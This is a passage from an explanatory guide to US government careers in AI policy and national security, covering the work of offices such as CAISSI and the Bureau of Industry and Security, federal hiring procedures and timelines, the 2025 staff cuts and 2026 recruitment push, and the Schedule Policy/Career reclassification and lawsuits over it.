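# Government and civil service careers in AI policy and national security

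## What people who work on AI in government do

Governments fund research on artificial intelligence, buy it for their own offices and armed forces, regulate the companies that build it, and try to learn what the newest systems can do. Most of the people who do this work are career officials, who are hired on merit and normally stay when the governing party changes. A smaller number are political appointees, who are chosen by a president or minister and normally leave when that person does.

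### Seven kinds of work

People who work on AI in government test AI models, write rules, enforce them, fund research, buy and deploy AI, coordinate agencies, and brief decision-makers. One person often does two of these in the same week, but they require different skills and come with very different powers.

Testing means putting a model through tasks to measure what it can do and how it fails. In the United States, much of this happens at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, formerly called CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The last two letters of its name stand for "super intelligence", the term US official documents have used for AI since autumn 2026 under an executive order of 29 September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion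 among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order changes only the word and keeps the existing legal definition of AI. NIST records that the centre's staff evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, members of the cyber team test whether a model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, running some trials automatically and others with human help.

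A rule-writer turns a general aim into text precise enough for a company to follow. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, an official who drafts a rule on AI chips must specify which chips it covers and where sellers may not send them. Officials also draft many documents that companies don't have to follow, even in final form. One example is a CAISSI document on how to measure "uplift", the difference that access to AI makes to how well people carry out a task. In December 2026 the draft was open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

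Enforcement begins when someone may have broken a rule, even one that doesn't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has investigated companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products. The lawyer on such a case has to establish what the product does and compare that with the advertisement. This example and the one about chip exports come from *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and wants more people to work on AI risk. The guide is a useful overview of the offices, but its purpose is to recruit people.

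People who fund research decide which projects go ahead and who runs them. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much university science, is setting up an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers shared access to computing power and data. The foundation's officials chose the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin to run the centre jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

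Buying AI takes technical judgement as well as knowledge of contract law, because the seller usually knows far more about the product than the buyer. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, has an agreement with CAISI to evaluate models at the point of purchase for USAi, a service that offers AI tools to federal agencies. One task is to check a model before any agency's staff use it. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) deploys a great deal of AI. For instance, its staff fit algorithms to satellite images to find patterns. According to 80,000 Hours, US departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024 and $69 million on national AI research institutes.

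Coordination is needed because several agencies usually have a claim on the same problem. For example, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director in the White House, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government systems) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It must also bring in AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, though neither is required to take part. Someone then has to get them all to agree on who scans which software and whose flaws to fix first.

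Finally, some staff brief decision-makers on what they need to know before they decide. CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which studies frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time), writes memos and briefings for other parts of the government. The centre assessed GLM-5.2, for example, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. After such an assessment, a briefer explains to officials who won't read the test scores how capable the model is and whether that matters for national security.

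### Departments, agencies, regulators and executive offices

All seven kinds of work happen mostly in the executive branch, the part of a government that carries out the law. Its largest units are departments, which many countries call ministries. Each covers a broad field such as defence, energy or commerce. The United States has 15, and the secretaries who lead them form the core of the president's cabinet.

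An agency has a narrower job than a department and is often part of one. NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, are both part of the Commerce Department. American officials also use "agency" loosely for any executive body, including whole departments, as in the first section of Executive Order 14409. A regulator is an agency that makes or enforces rules for people and companies outside the government, such as the Federal Trade Commission or, for exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

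An executive office is the staff around the head of government. The Executive Office of the President has about 2,000 people in more than 20 offices, by 80,000 Hours' undated count, and oversees an executive branch of about three million people. Its offices include the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's spending plans, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. These offices are close to the president, but their staff have a poor view of how agencies carry out policy, which 80,000 Hours counts among the offices' main weaknesses.

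Three instruments direct all these bodies, and the strongest is law. Congress creates agencies, sets their missions and can abolish them, and a president cannot override a law by order.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It names an official, a task and often a deadline. For example, Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave several department heads 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA uses those measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The department heads also had to design a voluntary scheme through which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by late August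 2026 the scheme existed and the NSA had a key role in it.

The order's limits also matter to anyone considering a job under it. Officials must carry it out within existing law and with money that Congress has already provided. The Office of Management and Budget's task under one clause is only to find out whether any current grant programme has relevant funds to spare. Another clause rules out any reading of the section that would let officials create a compulsory licence for new models. Existing law also limited the renaming of AI. Trump could change the wording of letters, websites and policy documents, but the statute still reads "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser received 60 days to draft a definition to put before Congress.

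An agency's budget determines how much of its mission it can carry out. Each year the president proposes how to spend roughly $6 trillion, and Congress decides the actual sums. Most of the money is already committed to programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, so officials compete over the rest. CAISI, for example, has a small budget for its mandate. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, from measurement science to the analysis of global competition. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November.

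### Four questions about any post

Job titles say little about government work. "Adviser", "specialist" and "director" can each describe someone with real authority or someone with none. Four questions are more informative:

1. What power does the office have?
2. Who appoints the holder, and who can remove them?
3. What information may the holder see?
4. How long does the holder stay?

80,000 Hours distinguishes formal power, the legal authority to spend, regulate or sue, from informal power, the ability to influence the people who hold that authority. An office can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

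A model tester at CAISSI works for an office with almost no formal power over companies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its mission doesn't let it block a release. Any influence a tester has depends on the quality of the findings and who reads them.

NIST's vacancy notice for the Frontier Assessment team, issued before the change of name, gives the terms of appointment. NIST used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates where qualified people are scarce. The new employee may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. The agency may extend the appointment up to four years without a new competition. The job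 resembles a career post in that hiring is based on technical merit, but it isn't permanent.

Testers see information that outsiders don't, including models that companies have not yet released. However, CAISI leads the *unclassified* evaluations, and the benchmark used to decide which models are "covered" is classified. Only testers with a security clearance (a formal finding that a person may receive secret material) could see it.

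White House offices cannot make law, but their staff can steer agencies towards the president's priorities and broker compromises between them. This informal power can be very large. In early October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, the Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its leaders can influence other departments only as far as those departments believe the president supports them.

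The president can hire such an adviser almost at will and dismiss one about as easily. Section 105 of title 3 of the US Code, which appears in govinfo's *Assistance and services for the President*, lets the president appoint White House Office staff and set their pay without regard to other laws on government employment. But 80,000 Hours estimates that only about a tenth of White House staff are political appointees, and the rest are career officials. Most White House posts require a security clearance, which can take from a few months to more than a year to get and may give the holder access to intelligence that few testers ever see.

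An appointed adviser stays at most until the administration ends, often leaves much sooner, and can lose their influence on leaving. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was the official who coordinated the departments' work on AI. When she and others left their posts, the coordination lapsed. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the rush to replace it.

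The two jobs are less separate in practice than on an organisation chart. Officially, CAISSI reports to the director of NIST. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House connection had become more direct, and that someone had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of the president's offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If the account is right, a tester's findings may now reach the president's staff faster, and those staff have more opportunity to soften them. A candidate would do well to ask the first two questions about the office's actual chain of command as well as the official one.

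Citizenship and location limit who can take these jobs. US federal employers usually ask for citizenship, and CAISSI requires it of all its employees. CAISSI's staff work in person in Washington or downtown San Francisco, although the centre allows other arrangements for some people who are not regular staff. The San Francisco office is unusual, since the White House and the headquarters of most departments are in or around Washington. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a CAISSI advertisement from December 2025, set the same conditions on citizenship and location. On 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring. The only standing opportunity listed on its careers page was a research associateship with the Applied Systems team, which takes applications each February and August.

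## Career civil service posts and how they are filled

How career officials are hired, and how easily they can lose their jobs, depends on which part of the civil service they work in. US law divides federal civilian staff into three services. The largest is the competitive service, which had about 1.2 million people in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Agencies fill its posts through open competition, under rules that date back to the Pendleton Act of 1883. Before that law, most federal jobs went to people with the right party or personal connections.

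The excepted service consists of posts that a statute, the president or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, has exempted from the competitive hiring rules. It covers intelligence officers and most government lawyers, including those who might work on a case about AI advertising. The Senior Executive Service consists of managers, most of them career officials, who run large programmes and rank just below the president's top appointees.

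Most office jobs in the competitive service have a grade on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. The grade determines the pay range and shows roughly how senior the post is. A new graduate often enters at GS-5 or GS-7, while someone at GS-14 or GS-15 usually leads a team or is a recognised expert. Some agencies have their own scales. NIST, for instance, uses a few broad bands, and its job announcements list the GS grade equivalent to the experience required.

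New employees serve a probationary period, usually of one year. In the excepted service it is called a trial period and can last two years. After that, an agency that wants to dismiss someone must normally give notice and reasons, hear a reply and defend the decision on appeal. Probationers have very little of this protection. Officials in Schedule Policy/Career, a category for policy-influencing posts in force since 2026, lose most of it even after probation. Until April 2025, probationers became permanent automatically unless their agency acted. Under an executive order issued that month, their employment ends unless the agency issues a written certificate like the one in CAISI's vacancy notice.

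### From the manager's request to the first day

A competitive hire begins when a manager needs someone and has the money to pay them. Funding is often the first cause of delay. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy non-profit, notes in its map of the hiring process that agencies hesitate to hire under stopgap budgets, and that Congress and the president enacted 47 of these between fiscal years 2010 and 2022, some lasting almost six months. Since October 2025, the manager has also needed each vacancy approved by a "strategic hiring committee", which every agency must set up.

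The manager and the personnel office then check the position description, which lists the duties, and confirm the grade. They also do a job analysis, or confirm an old one, to identify the skills the duties require. This can be quick for a familiar job, but AI posts change fast, and the Federation found that rewriting an outdated description can add weeks or months.

Next the agency posts an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. The announcement must state the grade, starting pay, duties, deadline and basis for rating applicants. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued on 29 May 2025, added four essay questions for posts at GS-5 and above. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

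When the announcement closes, personnel specialists remove ineligible applicants, such as non-citizens. They check the rest against the minimum qualifications, then assess and rank those who pass. For years, agencies usually did this with a questionnaire on which applicants rated their own skills, often from one to five. The Merit Hiring Plan directed agencies to stop ranking people this way and to use at least one technical or alternative assessment, such as a work sample or a structured interview. It also introduced the "rule of many", under which an agency sends the manager everyone above a cut-off, which can be a score, a number of people or a percentage of the eligible applicants. Veterans receive preference in the ranking.

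The manager reads the applications on the resulting list, called a certificate, and chooses whom to interview. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies have wide discretion at this stage, and one may interview ten people once while another interviews two people twice. In fiscal 2024, 88% of managers reported choosing someone from their certificate. Among those who chose nobody, 39% were dissatisfied with every candidate.

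After the chosen candidate accepts a tentative offer, the agency starts a background investigation, which can take months if the post requires a security clearance. The agency then makes a formal offer and sets a start date.

### The 101-day average

OPM reported that this process took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* puts the 2023 average at 101.2 days, one day longer than in 2022 and four longer than in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists divides the 101 days into 55 from the request to an accepted offer and 46 from acceptance to the first day at work. This split probably describes hires made in fiscal 2023, because the Federation published it in October 2024, before agencies' reports for fiscal 2024 were due.

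Nearly half of the time therefore passes after the candidate accepts. Under the Merit Hiring Plan, agencies were to bring the whole process below 80 days. If the 46 days after acceptance did not change, agencies would have to cut the first stage from 55 days to less than 34. A better announcement or a faster ranking would shorten only that first stage.

The average time to hire is also a poor guide to how long an applicant waits. *Updated Guidance and Reporting Requirements for Time to Hire* (Hinton, 2024) sets out OPM's method, which counts calendar days from when the manager validates the need, generally when the request goes to the personnel office, until the new employee starts work. The count includes direct hires but leaves out senior executives and political appointees. Hinton also told agencies to begin reporting a separate figure that starts on the day a person applies.

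Agencies share certificates more now than they did in 2024, which lets a manager hire from a list of candidates that another manager's announcement produced. Time to hire is then counted from the second manager's request, so the hire will look fast even if the candidate has been on the list for months. More sharing could therefore lower the average even if no applicant's wait gets shorter.

Agencies can also miscalculate how long they take to hire. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an inspector general's review of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The inspector general found that in fiscal 2024 the GAO had excluded certain data from its time-to-hire calculations and had been inconsistent about when hiring began.

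It is hard to tell whether the Merit Hiring Plan has worked, because the latest available governmentwide average hiring time, 101 days in fiscal 2024, predates the plan. The CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026), from the forum of agencies' personnel chiefs, repeats the plan's target but gives no new average. The target was not new, since OPM's 2024 instructions already measured hires against an 80-day model.

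### Direct-hire authority at CAISI

When NIST used direct-hire authority for the Frontier Assessment vacancy at CAISI, nobody rated or ranked the applicants, and veterans' preference didn't apply. The personnel office checked each application against the minimum qualifications and forwarded all those that met them. This saves a stage but leaves the selecting official to sort the applicants.

Applicants for the lower of the two bands on offer at CAISI needed at least a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12 or above. They had to show that they understood machine learning or software engineering, had done technical AI research or built software systems, and had worked in a technical team. The higher band required a year at the level of GS-14, including experience of leading technical teams and projects. Unpaid work counted towards both requirements but a degree did not, so a new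 PhD had to present doctoral research as experience. All applicants also had to demonstrate four general competencies from the government's standard for IT jobs, including customer service.

Applicants had to fit all of this into a two-page résumé. USAJOBS has enforced that limit on every résumé since 27 September 2025, when the government dropped the much longer federal format. CAISI's reviewers read only the first two pages of anything longer. To get credit for a job, an applicant had to give its dates by month and year and the number of hours worked. An academic CV with a long list of publications could therefore be rejected before anyone with technical knowledge saw it. The form also included the Merit Hiring Plan's four essay questions. Answers were optional and unscored, and applicants had to certify that they had written them without AI.

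Most of the other conditions of federal employment remained. The new employee had to pass a drug test and a suitability check, and file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting. Well-qualified displaced federal employees kept their right to special priority. The authority also does not shorten the time between offer and first day.

For the CAISI post, reviewers assessed qualifications from the résumé, an optional cover letter and supporting documents. Direct hiring may come to involve more assessment than this. In February 2026 OPM issued separate guidance on using assessments with direct-hire authority, which appears in its *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*.

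### The cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump froze civilian hiring across the executive branch. Agencies could not fill vacant posts or create new ones, with exceptions mainly for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. Trump extended the freeze twice, until 15 October 2025, when a new order replaced it with annual staffing plans. ExecutiveGov reported that until an agency had an approved plan for fiscal 2026, it could hire one person for every four who left. The same broad exceptions applied, and the rule did not cover the intelligence agencies or the Executive Office of the President. AI posts in defence and intelligence were therefore much easier to fill than similar posts in a civilian department.

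In a review of 2025, OPM expected about 317,000 employees to leave that year and counted only 68,000 new hires. Around 154,000 of those leaving had accepted "deferred resignation", which let them resign in advance and stay on the payroll until a later date. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, described 92% of the departures as voluntary, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. "Voluntary" should be read with some caution, because many people decided to resign while the administration was preparing layoffs.

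Other counts differ from OPM's. Fortune (2026) gives 386,826 departures and about 122,000 hires between January 2025 and January 2026. About 17,000 of the departures were layoffs. The GAO counted about 66,000 hires in the first half of 2025, nearly as many as OPM reports for the whole year. The three counts probably cover different groups of workers or slightly different periods. By OPM's figures, nearly five people left for each one who joined, compared with just over three by Fortune's.

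Thousands of those who left were on probation. They were the easiest to dismiss because an agency did not have to build a case against each one or defend it on appeal. Formal layoffs are slower and must take account of length of service and veteran status. Recent AI hires were especially exposed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had started a drive to recruit specialists, many of whom were still on probation when the dismissals began in February 2025. Some experienced staff were also at risk, because some employees start a new probationary period when they change jobs or are promoted. Government Executive (2026) notes that the mass firings hit newly promoted staff as well as new hires.

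### The hiring push of 2026

By spring 2026 the government was recruiting again, mainly young people and technologists. A new website for early-career applicants advertised internships and entry-level posts in technology, contracting and human resources. Its video featured football players and the singer Kid Rock. Kupor said in May that it was "an amazing time to be in public service" (WTOP, *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*, 2026).

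In the summer, OPM told agencies to set aside posts and money in their staffing plans for technology and early-career hires. Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026) reported a governmentwide goal that at least 33% of external hires be early-career workers. According to CDO Magazine, agencies must also make at least 60% of their competitive-service hires from shared certificates and give every external candidate a validated technical assessment.

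OPM has to manage all this after cutting its own staff by a third in 2025. According to HR Dive, the GAO concluded that the losses had reduced the agency's institutional knowledge and capacity to operate.

### Whether slow hiring is the main obstacle

Officials of both parties have treated slow hiring as the central problem in federal recruitment. Apter (2024), in *Breaking down the recent memo on improving the federal hiring process*, put the wait at more than twice the private sector's. An engineer with two offers may well take the one that arrives three months earlier. The government publishes no data on how many candidates turn down offers or why, so it is unknown how often this happens.

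In a January 2026 CHCO Council survey of personnel chiefs and their deputies, 76% put uncompetitive pay among their top three barriers to hiring digital specialists, a group that includes AI staff. The next most common answer was too little investment in recruitment, at 36%, and no other answer reached 30%. Respondents also complained that hiring was slow and too complex. The group surveyed is small, and nearly half of the council's members had been in their jobs for less than a year. The answers also reflect what respondents believe about candidates, who may have other reasons for not taking these jobs.

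Besides being slow, federal hiring often assesses applicants poorly, and speeding it up could make this worse. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists found that 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied solely on a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. That system favours applicants who rate themselves generously, and a personnel specialist can't easily tell from a résumé who can evaluate an AI model. A proper test takes time to design and mark, so the better assessments required by the Merit Hiring Plan make its 80-day target harder to meet. The extra days may be worth it if they save a manager from having to advertise the post again.

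Shared certificates were meant to solve both problems, and their record is some of the best evidence that speed isn't the main constraint. In an undated paper on cross-government hiring, OPM listed 3,529 qualified candidates whom agencies could hire immediately, 1,829 of them in technology, including people recruited through the US Tech Force. These candidates had already been through the announcement and assessment stages, but they still needed an agency with an approved post, the money for it and a manager willing to choose them.

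Managers have often been unwilling to hire from a pool of candidates that another agency screened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* explains that agencies did not trust screening they hadn't run themselves. OPM guidance requires an agency that uses another's certificate, or list of eligible candidates, to verify that the original criteria suit its post, and in practice this became a second round of screening. Some agencies asked for a pool of candidates and then hired slowly, or found that their needs had changed before they hired anyone. The Federation recommends having the experts whom agencies trust most help design the assessment at the start.

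Job security is harder to measure, but it probably matters most to the people the government now wants. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that helps agencies recruit, told Government Executive that making it easier to join would not be enough if the jobs had become less stable. The Partnership has long campaigned for a stronger civil service, but the facts support its view. A graduate who joined in 2026 knew that the government had dismissed thousands of recent recruits the year before, and that a job could now end after a year if nobody signed a certificate. In November 2026 Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, went to Texas Christian University to urge students to consider federal careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*). Faster hiring would shorten the wait for students who apply, but it would not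 give other students a new reason to apply.

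## Political appointees and career officials

At the start of the second Trump administration, about 4,000 of the 2.3 million federal workers were political appointees. The count is from Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), a filing in one of the lawsuits over federal job protections. Appointees don't go through the ranking and certificates that agencies use to fill career posts. They hold most of the top jobs in departments, so almost every career official works for one, directly or indirectly.

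### The kinds of appointment

Senate-confirmed appointees are the most senior. The president nominates them and the Senate votes on each one. They include the department secretaries, most of the officials directly below the secretaries, and the director of NIST. Many statutes give powers to these officials by title, so their subordinates can sign a rule or award a grant only if an appointee has delegated that power to them.

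Most members of the Senior Executive Service are career managers, but some are non-career executives. Non-career executives do not compete for their posts, and their agency can remove them at any time. The law allows them to make up at most a tenth of the service across the government, and reserves some posts for career staff where the public needs to trust that the work is impartial.

Schedule C covers more junior appointees, such as speechwriters, confidential assistants and policy advisers, who usually work for a more senior one. President Eisenhower created it in 1953 to separate jobs that should change hands with the administration from jobs that should not. President Trump added Schedule G on 17 July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), Schedule C is for "confidential or policy-determining" positions, and Schedule G is for non-career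 positions of a "policy-making or policy-advocating" character. Determining policy differs little from making it, and in practice the new schedule gives the president another way to place supporters in policy jobs.

A special government employee is a temporary official whom the government expects to employ for at most 130 days in any 365. Many are scientists who sit on advisory committees, but a president can also use the category to bring in a political ally who doesn't want to give up a private career. These officials may keep outside jobs and income that a regular employee would have to drop. They are still subject to the criminal law against working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver.

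| Type of post | Selection | Usual tenure | Removal | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary career post | Merit, usually by open competition | Indefinite, across administrations | For cause after probation, with notice and appeal | Delegated; often drafts, tests, advises or manages |
| Schedule Policy/Career | Merit, as for the post's previous category | Indefinite on paper | At will, with no outside appeal | Delegated; senior policy and management work |
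| Senate-confirmed | President nominates, Senate votes | Until the president leaves, often less | By the president, in most posts at will | Powers that statutes assign to the office |
| Non-career executive | Agency head, with White House involvement | As above | At will | Runs offices and programmes |
| Schedule C | Agency, for a more senior appointee | Usually as long as that appointee | At will | Mostly advice and support |
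| Schedule G | Agency, with White House involvement | Until the administration ends | At will | Makes or advocates policy |
| Special government employee | Any of several routes | At most 130 expected days a year | Usually at will | Varies from committee member to presidential adviser |

### How Schedule Policy/Career works

Like career officials, people in Schedule Policy/Career jobs are hired on merit and are supposed to stay when the president changes, but agencies can dismiss them almost as easily as they can dismiss political appointees.

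Trump first created the category in October 2020, under the name Schedule F, and President Biden abolished it the next year. In April 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) added a rule that let employees appeal if an agency moved them into such a category against their will. On 20 January 2025 Trump restored the 2020 order and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. The order required agency heads to look for career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Congress used that phrase in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 for posts without the usual job protections, and most of the legal dispute is about what it means. OPM interpreted it broadly in its instructions, including posts that involve working with proposed regulations or other policy proposals before publication. That would plausibly cover an official who drafts export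 rules for AI chips.

The second step was a regulation, the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), published on 6 February and in effect from 9 March. It cancelled the 2024 protections and exempted Schedule Policy/Career posts from the statutory procedures for dismissing people for misconduct or poor performance. Of the 40,500 public comments on the proposal, 94% opposed it.

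The regulation left the choice of posts to the president, probably because a list that the president signs is harder to challenge in court as arbitrary. Courts can strike down an agency's decision on that ground under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the president is not an "agency" under that law. In an earlier case, *NTEU v. Horner*, a court rejected OPM's removal of posts from the competitive service because OPM had not justified it.

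On 3 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14410, which has a 229-page appendix listing the positions moved to Schedule Policy/Career. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) turns the appendix into a dataset and counts more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. About 8,000 people hold these positions, since several employees can share one position description. According to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, 97% of the positions are at GS-15 or above. The Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, is among the five departments with the most transfers. Coverage varies widely by agency. The Office of Management and Budget moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518, including some at GS-13 and GS-14, while the Department of Agriculture moved 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

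Agencies had seven days to notify the affected employees. Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, told agencies to date every conversion 3 June and attached guidance that included a sample termination notice.

An employee in one of these posts loses three kinds of protection:

- The agency no longer has to give advance notice and reasons or hear a reply before a dismissal.
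- The employee cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that reviews dismissals. OPM also reads a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Fausto*, to mean that employees whom Congress excluded from this system can't take the dismissal to a federal district court instead.
- The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, no longer investigates complaints of retaliation or political discrimination. Agencies must write their own rules against these practices, and whistleblower complaints go to the agency's general counsel, according to Defense One (2026).

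The third loss may matter most to someone who evaluates AI models or checks whether a weapon works as claimed. In most departments the general counsel is a political appointee, so an official who reports that the leadership has suppressed a finding would be complaining to a member of that leadership.

The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* says that agencies will fill the posts on merit and "not political affiliation", and it creates a separate bonus pool for the people in them. New hires do not serve a trial period, but this exemption helps them little because the agency can dismiss them at any time. Unlike Schedule C and Schedule G appointees, employees in these posts can still qualify for severance pay, unless the agency states in writing that it dismissed them for misconduct or poor performance.

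### The lawsuits

Three challenges were open in the autumn of 2026, and no court had ruled on whether the schedule is lawful. The most advanced is in Washington, where a whistleblower group and an association of federal employees and retirees sued OPM. They revised their complaint in June to cover the new order, and in August the government asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Both sides had finished their main arguments on that request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The plaintiffs have also asked to keep secret the names of seven affected members who gave statements.

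The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump returned to office. The government moved to dismiss that case on 7 October 2026, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* showed no decision by 18 October. The third case, in Maryland, has progressed least. Its plaintiffs include Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and several large unions. One of those unions, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), dropped its own suit to join, according to Karira, Price and Martire's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2025). The plaintiffs asked in March for permission to file a new complaint, and the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* listed no answer by 19 October.

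Other cases could matter as much to career staff. On 11 September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts paused use of the hiring essay question about advancing the president's priorities, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment. OPM replaced the question and told agencies to ignore answers to the old one, according to AFGE, which brought the case. In August AFGE and three other unions challenged a rule that lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals itself, including employees outside Schedule Policy/Career.

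The administration has also dismissed some career officials by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In early December a judge allowed a fired immigration judge's challenge to one such dismissal to go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If courts eventually accept the constitutional argument for ordinary employees, a post's schedule will matter much less.

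### Accountability and independence

The administration argues that voters choose a president, that the president can act only through subordinates, and that subordinates who cannot be removed are free to ignore the election result. "This is very much about accountability," Kupor told reporters, according to MeriTalk. The June order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter believed they could do so for serious underperformance.

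OPM also makes a historical argument, which is stronger than its critics usually admit. The reformers behind the Pendleton Act of 1883 restricted hiring but left managers largely free to dismiss people. They reasoned that a politician would gain little by firing someone if he could not give the job to a supporter. For about six decades, merit employees had no right to appeal a dismissal. On this view, merit hiring is what prevents patronage, and later protections against dismissal went too far.

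The argument is weakest on whether agencies will still hire on merit once the posts are empty. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes JD Vance proposing, before he became vice president, to fire mid-level officials and "replace them with our people". It also quotes the White House's claim that the June order helps to "dismantle the deep state". The survey figures measure only what supervisors believe about removing any employee. They don't show that senior policy staff perform badly or resist lawful instructions more than others do.

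The critics also object to who is on the list. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*, the list includes lawyers who decide whether an agency's actions are legal, budget and personnel managers, and career staff of independent commissions. Bednar also found epidemiologists and health scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on it, and it isn't clear from their titles what policy they make. An expert who can lose a job over an unwelcome answer has a reason to soften it, and the agency head may never find out.

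The plaintiffs argue that Congress meant the 1978 phrase to describe only political appointees, because it came from Eisenhower's description of Schedule C. OPM replies that the phrase describes the character of a position and does not mention politics. The Supreme Court has never defined the phrase. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which helps the plaintiffs, but the Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain how that applies to a president's reading.

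Both sides can also point to the size of the list. OPM had estimated that the category might cover 50,000 people, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) called the order "more restrained than expected". Bednar, who has long opposed the policy, thinks the restraint is tactical because a list made up mostly of senior managers is easier to defend in court, and a win would make it easier to add others. In August, Wagner (2026) provided some support for this view, reporting in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that agencies had begun to advertise jobs as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for it.

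### Evidence on appointees, alignment and turnover

Three studies are relevant to the argument, though none examines Schedule Policy/Career. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared federal programmes run by politically appointed bureau chiefs with those run by career chiefs, using scores out of 100 that the George W. Bush administration gave to about 600 programmes for their design, management and results. Programmes under appointees scored about five or six points lower after Lewis allowed for other differences between the programmes.

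The appointees had more education and more management experience outside government than the career chiefs, but neither was related to the scores. The career chiefs had spent longer in their posts and in the bureau, and both were related to the scores. The result is more credible because the Bush White House had no obvious reason to mark down its own appointees. However, presidents do not assign appointees at random, and they may send them to the programmes that are already in trouble or hardest to run.

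Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, give the administration some support. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and studied officials who manage government contracts. A Democratic contracting officer, for example, becomes misaligned when a Republican president takes office, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under different presidents. Misaligned officers' cost overruns were higher by 8% of the average overrun, so if contracts ran over by 10% on average, a misaligned officer's would run over by about 10.8%.

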